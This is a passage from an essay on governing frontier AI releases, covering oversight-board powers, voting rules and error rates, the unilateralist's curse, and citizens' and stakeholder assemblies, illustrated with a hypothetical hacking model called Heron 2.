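On policy, Meta also controls when the board gives advice and on what. In January 2025 the company announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with community notes, which users write and rate. It did not consult the board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. Ten months later the board accepted a narrower question from Meta, about which countries to leave out when Meta expanded the programme beyond the United States. The board replied in March 2026 that notes could cause harm in repressive states, in conflicts and around some elections. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community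 Notes Rollout*, noted that the board set out criteria for excluding countries or delaying the rollout there but did not tell Meta to halt the expansion.

The board also asked for a report every six months on how Meta was applying the criteria. Meta classed this request as "implementing in part" in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) and gave no date for the first report. On 9 September it announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, a step towards ending its fact-checking programme there, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*. The next day the Oversight Board (2026) stated that some of those countries certainly had the risk factors it had named, and that the first report had not arrived. It credited Meta with testing before a wider launch, as it had advised, but could only urge Meta to follow the rest of its advice.

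Meta had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to the *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). A response may be a refusal, so that number measures Meta's diligence in replying, not the board's influence.

The board's rulings bind Meta only on individual posts, and removing one video barely affects the company. Meta kept the final say over policy changes, which can affect millions of posts. A frontier release resembles a policy more than a post, because a company makes only a few each year and each can be worth a great deal of money. Meta's acceptance of binding rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would accept them on releases.

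### Powers between advice and decision

A body can have real influence over a release without having the final say. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects fifty older devices for refusing or checking a decision, several of which fall between advice and command. The paper presents these devices as illustrations, not as evidence that they would work for AI.

**Delay.** A body with this power can hold up a release for a fixed time but cannot prevent it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of quarantine, under which a ship waited outside the harbour for forty days because nobody could quickly tell what it carried. Delay is useful when the time itself reduces the danger. If Heron 2 waits for thirty days while hospitals repair their software, attackers will find fewer flaws to exploit. If the danger is that the model helps people design weapons, the delay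 helps only if someone uses the time to test the model or improve its safeguards. A mistaken delay costs the company no more than a month of sales, though that could be a lot if a competitor launches first.

**A duty to answer in writing.** Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges created in 1909, examines proposed laws before parliament votes. It cannot stop a bill, but its opinion appears with the bill, which puts public pressure on a government that goes ahead despite its objections. Meta's arrangement with its Oversight Board goes further by requiring the company to reply, currently within 60 days.

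Meta's reply on community notes shows how little a written answer can contain. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies' answers to include details that a communications department cannot easily invent, such as the decision-maker's name, a date and a number that someone else can measure. For a release, the answer should also come before the launch, because a company that replies two months afterwards has already done what the reviewers objected to.

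**Stop authority.** The head of security in the first Heron example held this power. Rosenbacke and colleagues trace it to the tribunes of the Roman people, whose office dates by tradition from 494 BC. The tribunes were best known for their veto, which Rosenbacke and colleagues describe as their only power, but tribunes also proposed laws. One weakness of the veto was that the tribune who used it could be removed. In 133 BC the tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed a land reform proposed by his colleague Tiberius Gracchus, who persuaded the people's assembly to remove Octavius from office and then passed the reform.

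Under stop authority, the company writes the proposal and an outside body can veto it. The six Democracy Levels do not include this arrangement. In them, the assembly writes the decision and the company may have a veto. An important advantage of stop authority for AI releases is that the outside body cannot force a company to release a dangerous model, though it can wrongly keep a useful one from people who need it. A body with full power to decide could order a company to release a model that the company's own engineers consider dangerous, which hardly anyone wants.

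**Approval with conditions.** A body that can only say yes or no to Heron 2 has to choose between the security firms that want it and the hospitals that fear it. If it can attach conditions, it could approve access for verified firms and require the company to report any misuse. Conditions work best on hosted models, where the company can enforce them. But a body may be tempted to attach too many. If it attaches forty, it is designing the product and will find it harder to judge the result impartially next time.

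### Limits on subject, time and trigger

Even a binding power can be limited to certain subjects. For its first five years, the Oversight Board ruled mainly on individual pieces of content. It published its first decision on a disabled account in June 2026, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. A body overseeing Heron 2 might similarly have the final say on hacking but not on price.

Rules can limit how long each use of a power lasts. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting a supervisor inside an AI company impose a short emergency stop immediately, which only an independent body could extend. The supervisor could then act on incomplete evidence without shutting down a product for a year.

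An expiry date ends the power itself unless someone renews it. Ovadya and colleagues allow for a process that binds a company for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. Legislatures call this a sunset clause, and Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the one the US Congress put on surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. An expiry date forces a new decision, but that decision may be to keep the power, as Congress did in 2006 when it made most of those surveillance powers permanent.

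The effect of an expiry date also depends on what expires. A company that dislikes oversight can simply wait for an overseer's power to lapse, but if its permission to sell a model lapses, it has to come back with fresh evidence. Permission to publish weights cannot usefully expire, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

The last limit on a power is the threshold that triggers it. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. An AI company could agree to a review of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or of every model above a certain score on a hacking test. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such rules move discretion to the people who define and measure the trigger, rather than abolishing it. A company that chooses the hacking test can pick one on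 which its models will never score high enough to trigger a review, so the overseer never gets to use its power.

### The enforcement ladder

A body with several grades of power must decide which to use first. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended starting with persuasion and moving to stronger measures only if the company does not cooperate. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar approach in bank supervision, where the supervisor starts with a question, then issues a warning and then an order, and can finally freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw the bank's licence. Most problems should be resolved with the milder measures, which let both sides spend less money and keep a working relationship.

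Weaker powers, such as issuing warnings, depend on stronger ones, such as giving orders. Suppose that obeying a warning would cost an AI company $20 million in lost sales, while the order that might follow if it refused would cost $400 million. A company that cares only about money will obey if it puts the chance of an order above 5%, because the expected cost of ignoring the warning is then more than $20 million. If the regulator has issued warnings for ten years without ever giving an order, the company may put the chance at 1%. The expected cost of ignoring the warning is then only $4 million, so the company will ignore it.

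Rosenbacke and colleagues use the Swiss bank Credit Suisse as a warning. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers, used many of them and expressed concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a regulator must use the powers it has.

The case can also be read another way, because FINMA said afterwards that its powers themselves needed strengthening. Withdrawing a very large bank's licence could also have started the panic that the regulator was trying to prevent. A sanction that would do so much damage is hard to threaten credibly, so a regulator needs strong measures just below it. For an AI company, these might include suspending one feature or halting sales to new customers before considering shutting down a model that hospitals already depend on.

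Stopping more releases does not by itself prove a regulator's resolve, since frequent stops may mean that the company's earlier checks are poor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge. They also want companies to use each stop, test it under independent observation, or state that they have done neither.

### The grades applied to releases

The table lists the grades roughly in order, from those that leave the company the most power to decide to those that leave it the least. The numbers in brackets are Democracy Levels, and the last column gives a plausible use for each grade.

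| Grade | What the outside body can do | What the company can still do | A release it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (1) | Recommend for or against release | Ignore the recommendation | A small update to a model already on sale |
| Advice with a duty to answer | Require published reasons before the launch | Launch once it has replied | A new model with no known dangerous abilities |
| Delay | Hold the launch for, say, 30 days | Launch on day 31 | A hacking model, while hospitals repair their software |
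| Default decision (2) | Write terms that apply automatically | Amend or veto them by a fixed procedure | A public chat model with disputed limits on its use |
| Approval with conditions | Restrict users, features or dates | Reject the terms and keep the model internal | Hosted access that the company can cut off |
| Stop authority | Block a launch, but not order one | Change the model and propose it again | A model whose risks the testers cannot yet estimate |
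| Final decision (3) | Decide whether and how to release | Show that the decision is infeasible | Publication of a powerful model's weights |
| Triggered decision (4) | Decide on every model above a threshold | Release models below the threshold alone | Publication of weights by a company that would rather not ask |
| Self-government (5) | Also change when and how reviews happen | Take part under the shared rules | A long series of high-risk releases |

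## How group size and voting rules change the risk of error

Even a body with a suitable grade of authority can make two kinds of error about a release. It can release a model it should have held back (a false approval) or hold back a model it should have released (a false rejection). If Heron 2 is harmful, a false approval may close a hospital. If it is safe, a false rejection leaves thousands of firms with flaws that the model would have found, though nobody will be able to say which later attacks it would have prevented.

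A body can avoid all false approvals by rejecting every model, or all false rejections by approving every model. Between these extremes, the balance between the two errors depends on how many people vote, how many votes a release needs and how accurate the voters are. In the simplest case, every model is either safe or harmful, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time recognises 80% of the safe models and 80% of the harmful ones.

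### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first theorem on this subject. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of them correct. Every member has the same chance p of being right, p is more than one half, and one member's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. A majority then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For an odd number of members n, the chance that the majority is right is

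P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of members who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With three members at 80%, the chance that all three are right is 51.2%. The chance that exactly two are right is 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

| Members | Accuracy of each member | Accuracy of the majority |
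|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 55% | 62.1% |
| 501 | 55% | 98.8% |
| 501 | 45% | 1.2% |

An assembly of 501 people who are each only slightly better than a coin toss can match a board of nine experts in accuracy. But if those people are slightly worse than a coin toss, the assembly is almost always wrong. This is a serious problem because designers of an assembly cannot easily know in advance whether citizens will be right 55% or 45% of the time about an unfamiliar danger.

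Adding members can also make a group less accurate if the newcomers know less. Three experts who are each right 90% of the time reach a correct majority 97% of the time. If two people who are each right 55% of the time join them, the figure drops to 93%.

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that one answer is correct. That is true of whether Heron 2 can break into a certain hospital's network, but may not be true of whether society should accept a 5% chance of a serious attack. Philosophers dispute whether questions of the second kind have correct answers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. The theorem therefore supports voting on the evidence more clearly than voting on the standard for acceptable risk.

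### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

Condorcet's theorem treats both kinds of mistake alike. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz separated them to study how companies and economies choose projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compared hierarchies, where a project must pass every level, with polyarchies, where any one unit can accept it. Hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, where everyone examines the project and it needs a minimum number of votes.

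The differences are large even with five reviewers who are each right 80% of the time. The last column assumes that 90% of models are safe and that a hierarchy or polyarchy stops reviewing a model as soon as the outcome is certain.

| Arrangement | Approvals needed | Safe models released | Harmful models released | Average reviews per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyarchy | Any 1 | 99.97% | 67% | 1.5 |
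| Committee with majority rule | 3 | 94% | 5.8% | 5 |
| Hierarchy | All 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 3.2 |

The hierarchy needs fewer reviews than the committee, because one refusal ends the review process. It can still take longer, since each reviewer has to wait for the previous one to finish, while committee members can all work at the same time.

In their 1984 paper, Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring polyarchy were the more plausible ones. That may be true of an ordinary economy, where a bad restaurant loses its owner's money and a good one can last for decades. With the figures in the table, letting any one reviewer approve is better than requiring unanimity only if a harmful release does less than nine times as much harm as a safe release does good. The harm from Heron 2 could easily exceed that. But unanimity rejects two out of three safe models, so a committee with a carefully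 chosen threshold may be better.

### How many votes a release should need

To find that threshold, let q be the chance that a model is safe before anyone votes, G the gain from releasing a safe model and L the loss from releasing a harmful one. Out of n reviewers, k vote for release. If the model is safe, the chance of getting exactly k votes is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If it is harmful, each vote for release is a mistake, so the chance is C(n, k) (1 − p)ᵏpⁿ⁻ᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives

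(p / (1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ,

which measures how strongly the vote favours safety. Releasing the model is worthwhile if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss. The board should therefore approve when

(p / (1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ ≥ (L / G) × (1 − q) / q.

This is a special case of a condition in Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper, for reviewers who are equally good at recognising safe and harmful models.

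Suppose nine reviewers vote independently, each is right 80% of the time on both safe and harmful models, and 90% of proposed models are safe. Exactly k votes for release are then 4²ᵏ⁻⁹ times as likely for a safe model as for a harmful one. The odds that a proposed model is harmful are 1/9, so release is worthwhile on average if this ratio exceeds 1/9 of the loss from a harmful release divided by the gain from a safe one. If the loss is 100 times the gain, the ratio must exceed about 11. Five votes give only 4 and six give 64, so the model needs six. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the ratio must exceed about 111 and the model needs seven votes, which give 1,024. If the loss is 10,000 times the gain, the ratio must exceed about 1,111 and the model needs eight votes, which give 16,384. If the loss equalled the gain, four votes would be enough, although that is a minority.

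The same figures give the odds that a model is safe after the vote, and the errors that each rule produces:

| Votes | Odds of safety after exactly this many votes | Safe models rejected if this is the minimum | Harmful models approved if this is the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 to 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 576 to 1 | 8.6% | 0.31% |
| 7 | 9,216 to 1 | 26% | 0.031% |
| 8 | 147,456 to 1 | 56% | 0.0019% |
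| 9 | 2,359,296 to 1 | 87% | 0.00005% |

Requiring eight votes is very safe, but it rejects more than half of the safe models. With better reviewers, the board can reject fewer of them. If each reviewer were right 90% of the time, seven votes would be enough even for a loss 10,000 times the gain, and the board would reject only 5% of safe models. If each were right only 70% of the time, the three cases would need six, eight and nine votes. Sah and Stiglitz proved more generally that, for equal error rates, the best rule moves towards a simple majority as reviewers improve.

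The threshold also depends on the estimates of q and L/G. If a company persuaded the board that 99% of models are safe, rather than 90%, the middle case would require six votes instead of seven. The ratio of loss to gain is partly a value judgment, so whoever sets the standard should fix it before the board sees the model.

If every voter is right 80% of the time and errs independently, the formula implies that the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin between yes and no votes. A vote of 7 to 2 is then as strong as one of 253 to 248. In a real assembly, such a close vote would suggest that these assumptions are wrong, because about 400 of 501 such voters would normally agree.

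### When everyone relies on the same evidence

The weakest assumption is that members make mistakes independently. Board members usually read the same company dossier, so a false test result can mislead all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that secret ballots do not prevent this, because people who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake for the same reason.

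Suppose 5% of dossiers are so misleading that each board member is right only 20% of the time, while each is right 80% of the time on the other 95%. A majority of nine is then right about 93% of the time, compared with 98% if no dossiers were misleading, and adding members cannot raise the board's accuracy above 95%.

The effect on false approvals is much larger. With independent errors, a rule of eight votes out of nine lets through 0.0019% of harmful models. With these dossiers it lets through 2.2%, more than a thousand times as many. Requiring all nine votes reduces this to 0.67%, but rejects 87% of safe models. If the board instead kept the eight-vote rule and had its own staff repeat the most important tests, so that only 1% of dossiers misled it, it would approve 0.44% of harmful models and reject slightly fewer safe ones. For a board that already has a strict voting rule, independent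 testing is probably more useful than another required vote.

A dossier shared by all members can decide the vote even if most of them ignore it. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled groups of animals in which each member follows either its own observation or a shared cue. A very large group is reliably right only if more than half of its members follow their own observations and those observations are correct. If each observation is right with probability r, more than 1/(2r) of the members must therefore follow their own.

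A large assembly voting by majority can overcome a wrong dossier from the company only if enough members judge independently. That share must exceed 62.5% for reviewers whose own tests are right 80% of the time, and about 91% for citizens who are right 55% of the time. If 40% of the reviewers relied on the dossier, only 48% of the assembly would have correct evidence of their own, and the assembly would be right exactly when the dossier was.

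### When small groups do better

In that situation, Kao and Couzin found that groups are most accurate at a limited and often small size. A small group sometimes contains, by luck, an unusually large share of people with good evidence of their own, while a large group almost never does. Accuracy rose steadily with group size in only 31% of the combinations of model settings they considered. The share of real decisions in which it does so may be quite different.

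Mirta Galesic, a social scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion about committees that decide many questions over time. The members find most questions easy, but on a few surprising ones most experts are wrong, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. *Social learning strategies* (Galesic, 2017) gives figures from several fields, including medical diagnosis, where individuals were right 81% of the time on easy cases and 41% on difficult ones. In election forecasting, the figures were 88% and 34%.

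If 60% of medical cases were easy, a single doctor with those figures would be right 65% of the time. A majority of seven doctors would be right 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 61%. The group of 101 gets nearly every easy case right and nearly every difficult case wrong. The group of seven gets 31% of the difficult cases right, because by chance it sometimes includes enough doctors who saw the problem.

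According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, randomly selected groups of about five to seven members have an advantage. The finding concerns majority votes on questions with a right answer, and Galesic did not think it counted against referendums or national elections, where people may want different things. For AI releases, it supports using a small board to judge test results but gives no reason to exclude citizens from setting the standard.

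Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved that larger groups keep improving, though they never become infallible, if members tend to be competent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Members tend to be competent if, for any given distance from 50%, their accuracy is at least as often that far above 50% as below it. Galesic's medical example doesn't meet this condition, because accuracy is sometimes 41%, nine points below 50%, but never 59%. The theorem and the earlier results are therefore both correct, but under different conditions. To find out which condition describes reviewers of AI models, someone would have to record their judgments on many models, including surprising ones, and compare these with what happened after release.

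Even where larger groups are more accurate, the difference may be small. A 1978 study by Hogarth found little gain in accuracy beyond 8 to 12 members, according to *Collective intelligence of random small crowds*. An assembly can also get some of the benefit of a small group by dividing into groups that vote separately. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* found that this makes a large group decide more like a smaller one, which may help when members share misleading evidence.

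### Voting against one's own evidence

A strict voting rule can also change how people vote. Suppose Heron 2 needs all nine votes, and one reviewer's test suggests that it is harmful. Her vote affects the result only if the other eight approve. If they do, and each votes on independent evidence, the odds that the model is safe are 147,456 to 1 even after counting her bad result. She could reasonably vote for release even if releasing a harmful model would lose 10,000 times what releasing a safe one would gain. But if all nine reviewers reason this way, the board will approve unanimously even when several tests have gone badly.

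Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed this problem for juries. Conviction corresponds to release here, since it is the decision that needs every vote. They showed that requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. Their result assumes that jurors think carefully about when their votes matter, which real jurors might not do.

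*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested this with groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well. The experiment therefore confirms that people sometimes vote strategically, but it does not confirm that unanimity is as harmful as the theory implies.

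Discussion may also solve the problem. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, allowed for mistrials and let jurors communicate, including through a straw poll before the real vote. If all the jurors want the same thing, they have no reason to lie in the poll, and everyone can then vote on the combined evidence. But if they are known to want different things, no voting rule gets all of them to reveal what they know, as Li and Suen (2009) explain in *Decision-making in Committees*. For example, a reviewer who hopes for a job at the company may describe a worrying test as inconclusive. A release board should therefore have its members file their test results before they discuss the decision, so that they have less chance to adjust the results.

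A unanimous vote may also be a sign of capture. *When Consensus Acquits* (Dewan) analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, that freed a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The political scientist Torun Dewan argues that the rule makes sense if someone may have taken control of the court. A captured court convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty, while one dissenting vote shows that the judges were free to disagree.

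If there is a 5% chance that the company controls the whole board of nine and can make it approve anything, a unanimous vote to approve is only about 3.6 times as likely for a safe model as for a harmful one. That is weaker evidence of safety than a 5 to 4 vote to approve, which is 4 times as likely for a safe model, and much weaker than an 8 to 1 vote, which is 16,384 times as likely. Dewan argues that any verdict other than unanimity is harder for a captor to arrange. This seems doubtful for an AI company that controls all nine members, because it could ask one of them to vote no. For that reason, rejecting every unanimously approved model would be a poor rule, but a board could sensibly have an outsider repeat the tests after a unanimous vote.

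### Leaving the work to others

The figures for larger groups also assume that each member works equally hard whatever the group's size. A single vote will often decide the case on a board of three but rarely in an assembly of 501, so assembly members have less reason to read the test results and may leave that to others.

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* found some evidence that people put in less effort in teams than alone. It recruited 47 teams of between one and 32 people for a realistic crisis-mapping task. The largest teams still outperformed the same number of people working separately, because they gained more from collaboration than they lost in effort. However, people mapping a disaster can divide up the work, while nine reviewers who read the same dossier mostly repeat each other's work.

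A larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one if its members put in less effort. If nine people skim the evidence and are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right 83% of the time. If three people study the evidence and are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right nearly 90% of the time.

Li and Suen describe a less obvious remedy, in which the board commits in advance to a higher standard of evidence than would be best once the evidence has been gathered. Members who are inclined to approve a model have little reason to investigate if weak evidence is enough, but they have to look for strong evidence if the board will reject anything less. The board will sometimes reject a model that its own evidence favours, and members will then be tempted to break the commitment. Some of the caution that people criticise in committees may therefore be useful, though it would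 be simpler to give each reviewer a different part of the testing and publish who did what.

### The cost of reaching agreement

So far all the voters have wanted the same result and disagreed only about the facts, but voters may also approve a release because it benefits them at other people's expense. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers how a person would choose a voting rule for a group, given two kinds of cost that change with the share of members who must agree.

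The first cost of a voting rule is the external cost, which is what a person expects to lose from decisions that others make against her interests. It is highest when any one member can decide for the whole group, and falls to zero under unanimity because she can veto whatever harms her. The second is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. This increases with the number of people who must agree, most steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few can hold out for large concessions. The best rule has the lowest total of the two. Simple majority has no special status, and different kinds of decision should have different rules.

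Suppose nine governments must choose a rule for approving the publication of powerful models' weights. If approval needs k votes, each government expects an external cost of $(90 − 10k) million and a decision cost of $k² million. The total is lowest with five votes, at $65 million. If the external cost were 60% higher, the total would be lowest with eight votes, at $80 million.

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that unanimity would always be best if reaching agreement cost nothing. *The Costs of Decision-Making* criticizes scholars for largely neglecting these costs, although they are the only economic reason for a group to accept less than unanimity.

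However, unanimity protects only people who have a vote. A patient in a tenth country could still suffer from a release that all nine governments approved. A strict rule also lets one government block a useful model to protect its own software industry, much as Madison feared that a minority would demand favours for its consent. For releases, the external cost of a rule should therefore include the harm from wrongly holding back models.

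### When any one developer can release

A voting rule can't prevent a harmful release if a developer can publish without a vote. Suppose five developers have each built a model with Heron 2's abilities, and any of them can publish the weights alone. The models are harmful, but each developer has a 5% chance of mistakenly concluding that its model is safe and publishing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 developers it is 64%.

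Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everyone involved cares only about the common good, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared it to an auction, where the winner may well have overpaid, since every other bidder valued the item less.

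The developers in this example form a polyarchy, with whole companies in place of reviewers. Careful testing inside each company lowers its 5% chance of error, but every new developer with a similar model raises the overall chance of publication. Under the principle of conformity that Bostrom and his colleagues proposed, each developer would give weight to the others' judgments before acting alone. The developers could share their evidence, follow a majority vote or let one common body decide. If the five agreed to publish only when at least three thought the model safe, the chance of publication would fall from 23% to about 0.12%.

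Both figures hold only if the developers' mistakes are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would be wrong together 5% of the time, and a majority vote would not help. Shared evidence therefore reduces both the severity of the curse and the benefit of majority voting. A vote is also hard to enforce, because four developers who follow the agreement cannot stop a fifth from publishing.

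*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, objects that acting alone has often been beneficial, and quotes Bostrom and his colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle. For example, a rule of conformity might silence an engineer who would report a danger against her colleagues' wishes. The objection is weaker for irreversible actions, such as publishing Heron 2's weights.

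## Large assemblies of citizens or stakeholders

If developers agreed to let one common body decide on releases, that body could be a large assembly of either citizens drawn by lot or delegates from groups such as hospitals, software firms and consumer associations. The citizens would usually know little about AI and have to learn about it from somebody. A delegate would already know the subject, but her employer would expect her to defend its interests.

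### Citizens drawn by lot

Few people accept an invitation to spend several weekends on public policy, so organisers usually invite thousands and draw the members from those who accept. They adjust the draw so that the assembly matches the population in age, sex, education and region. To find 40 members from French-speaking Switzerland for its *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, for example, the EPFL AI Center started with 7,000 residents whom the Federal Statistical Office had selected at random.

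An assembly can match the population in all these ways and still be unrepresentative, because people who volunteer to discuss AI probably find it more interesting or more worrying than most people do. To reduce this problem, Bagg proposes in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that service be compulsory, as it is for jurors.

The members then need a briefing. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow, and AI companies would have to adopt one of them to qualify for federal contracts. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, and AI companies could submit their own constitutions, so the companies would help teach the people who choose their rules.

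Members usually deliberate at small tables, where a facilitator makes sure everyone speaks, before the whole assembly meets to vote. This eases Madison's worry about a few dominant speakers, but it gives the facilitators some influence. All members count equally in the final vote.

### Seats for organised groups

Equal votes work badly when organisations choose whether to join, because an industry can sign up more members than its critics. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood and paper from responsibly managed forests, addresses this by weighting votes. Its highest body is a general assembly of more than 1,200 members, including forestry companies, environmental charities and Indigenous peoples' organisations. Each member joins an economic, environmental or social chamber. According to FSC's *Governance* page, each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between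 the global North and South. Within each half, organisations hold 90% of the votes and individuals 10%.

The organisations in each half-chamber therefore share 15% of the total vote, however many there are. If the northern economic half had 300 organisations, each would have 0.05% of the vote. If the southern social half had only 50, each would have 0.3%. If another 300 companies joined the northern economic half, each member's vote would count for half as much, and the group's share would stay at 15%.

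FSC members write the motions themselves, and each motion needs a proposer and two seconders. Before the 2025 assembly in Panama, members debated 49 motions over several months; 36 reached a vote and 16 passed, according to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The assembly debates each motion for only about fifteen minutes, so members have to do most of their persuading beforehand. To pass, a motion needs two-thirds of the total vote and a majority in every chamber, according to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*.

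The weights stop any chamber from outvoting the other two, but the rule requiring a majority in each chamber lets any one of them block a motion. In 2022 a motion to make wood tracing mandatory won 74% of the total vote but failed because the economic chamber voted against it by 54% to 46%, according to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. The opponents in that chamber held only about 18% of the total vote. Earthsight, an environmental group that campaigns against the FSC, regards this as an industry veto. But the other chambers have the same power, and at the same meeting they blocked a motion that 73% of the economic chamber supported. Three years later, members agreed only to evaluate a digital tracing system and discuss it further.

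An assembly on AI releases might have one chamber for developers, one for organisations that use AI models and one for groups exposed to the harm. Under FSC's rules, any chamber could block a motion, so the outcome could depend on how the motion was worded. The exposed groups could block a motion to release a model, but the developers could block a motion to hold it back, and the release would then go ahead. Such an assembly should therefore vote on permission to release whenever a false approval would be worse than a false rejection.

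Somebody also has to decide which groups get a chamber. According to FSC's *Motions Outcomes*, members proposed a fourth, Indigenous chamber in 2025, but the motion is not among those that passed. The problem would be harder for AI, because many of the people at risk belong to no organisation. Hospitals have associations, but future victims of AI-assisted bank fraud do not, and a lottery is one way to include them.

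### What AI companies have asked the public

Several AI companies have consulted large groups of ordinary people, mostly about how a model should behave.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements online and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's suggestions. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained a research model on the public's version and found it less biased than a model trained on the company's version, and about as good at mathematics and language. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released.

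Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, held the same year with Stanford University, brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met online in small groups to discuss how chatbots should give advice and treat their users. Majorities in every country accepted chatbots that act like humans or draw on past conversations, as long as users know about it. Meta published the results but had not promised to follow them.

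In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. One difficulty the teams reported was that people's views often changed, sometimes from day to day. OpenAI then set up a small team to continue the work. In 2025, the company surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave, compared their answers with its rules, and changed some of the rules.

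These exercises show that companies can gather detailed opinions from a thousand people and put some of those opinions into practice. They provide little evidence of how a company would treat an answer that meant giving up a product launch, because none of them included the question of whether to release a model.

### Assemblies with power over releases

Recent public assemblies have also covered broader subjects. The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals about privacy, transparency and human control. About 150 randomly selected Europeans took part in a three-month panel on democracy that also discussed AI. Its 23 recommendations will "inform" the European Commission's work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Neither body was asked to decide whether a company should release or pause a model.

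A proposal published in Fortune (2023) called for a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and local assemblies to write the policies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a citizens' assembly could slow the development of dangerous models if it reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of both AI companies and governments. Independence from governments would protect the assembly from national rivalries, but would also leave it without courts or police to enforce its decisions.

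*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a more detailed scheme that relies on stakeholders. Panels of citizens would discuss medium-risk systems, but "model safety committees" with members from different stakeholder groups would have the power to stop a system. Each committee would score a system from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted average of the committee's ratings of the harm, how easily someone could exploit the system, how easily others could repeat the misuse, and how many people are exposed. If the score were above 0.6, the committee could demand design changes or an impact assessment with 15 to 30 days of consultation. If it were above 0.8, the committee could temporarily suspend deployment.

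The choice of weights could decide whether a release goes ahead. Heron 2 might score 0.9 for harm, 0.8 for ease of exploitation, 0.9 for repetition and 0.4 for exposure. Its overall score would be 0.75 with equal weights, which is too low for the committee to suspend it, but 0.82 with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which is high enough.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia also promise civil society a veto, but in their detailed rules it works more like an appeal. Affected communities can petition for an independent review. The committee must then reconsider and the company must show that it has reduced the risk, but no assembly of citizens has the final say.

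### The French climate convention

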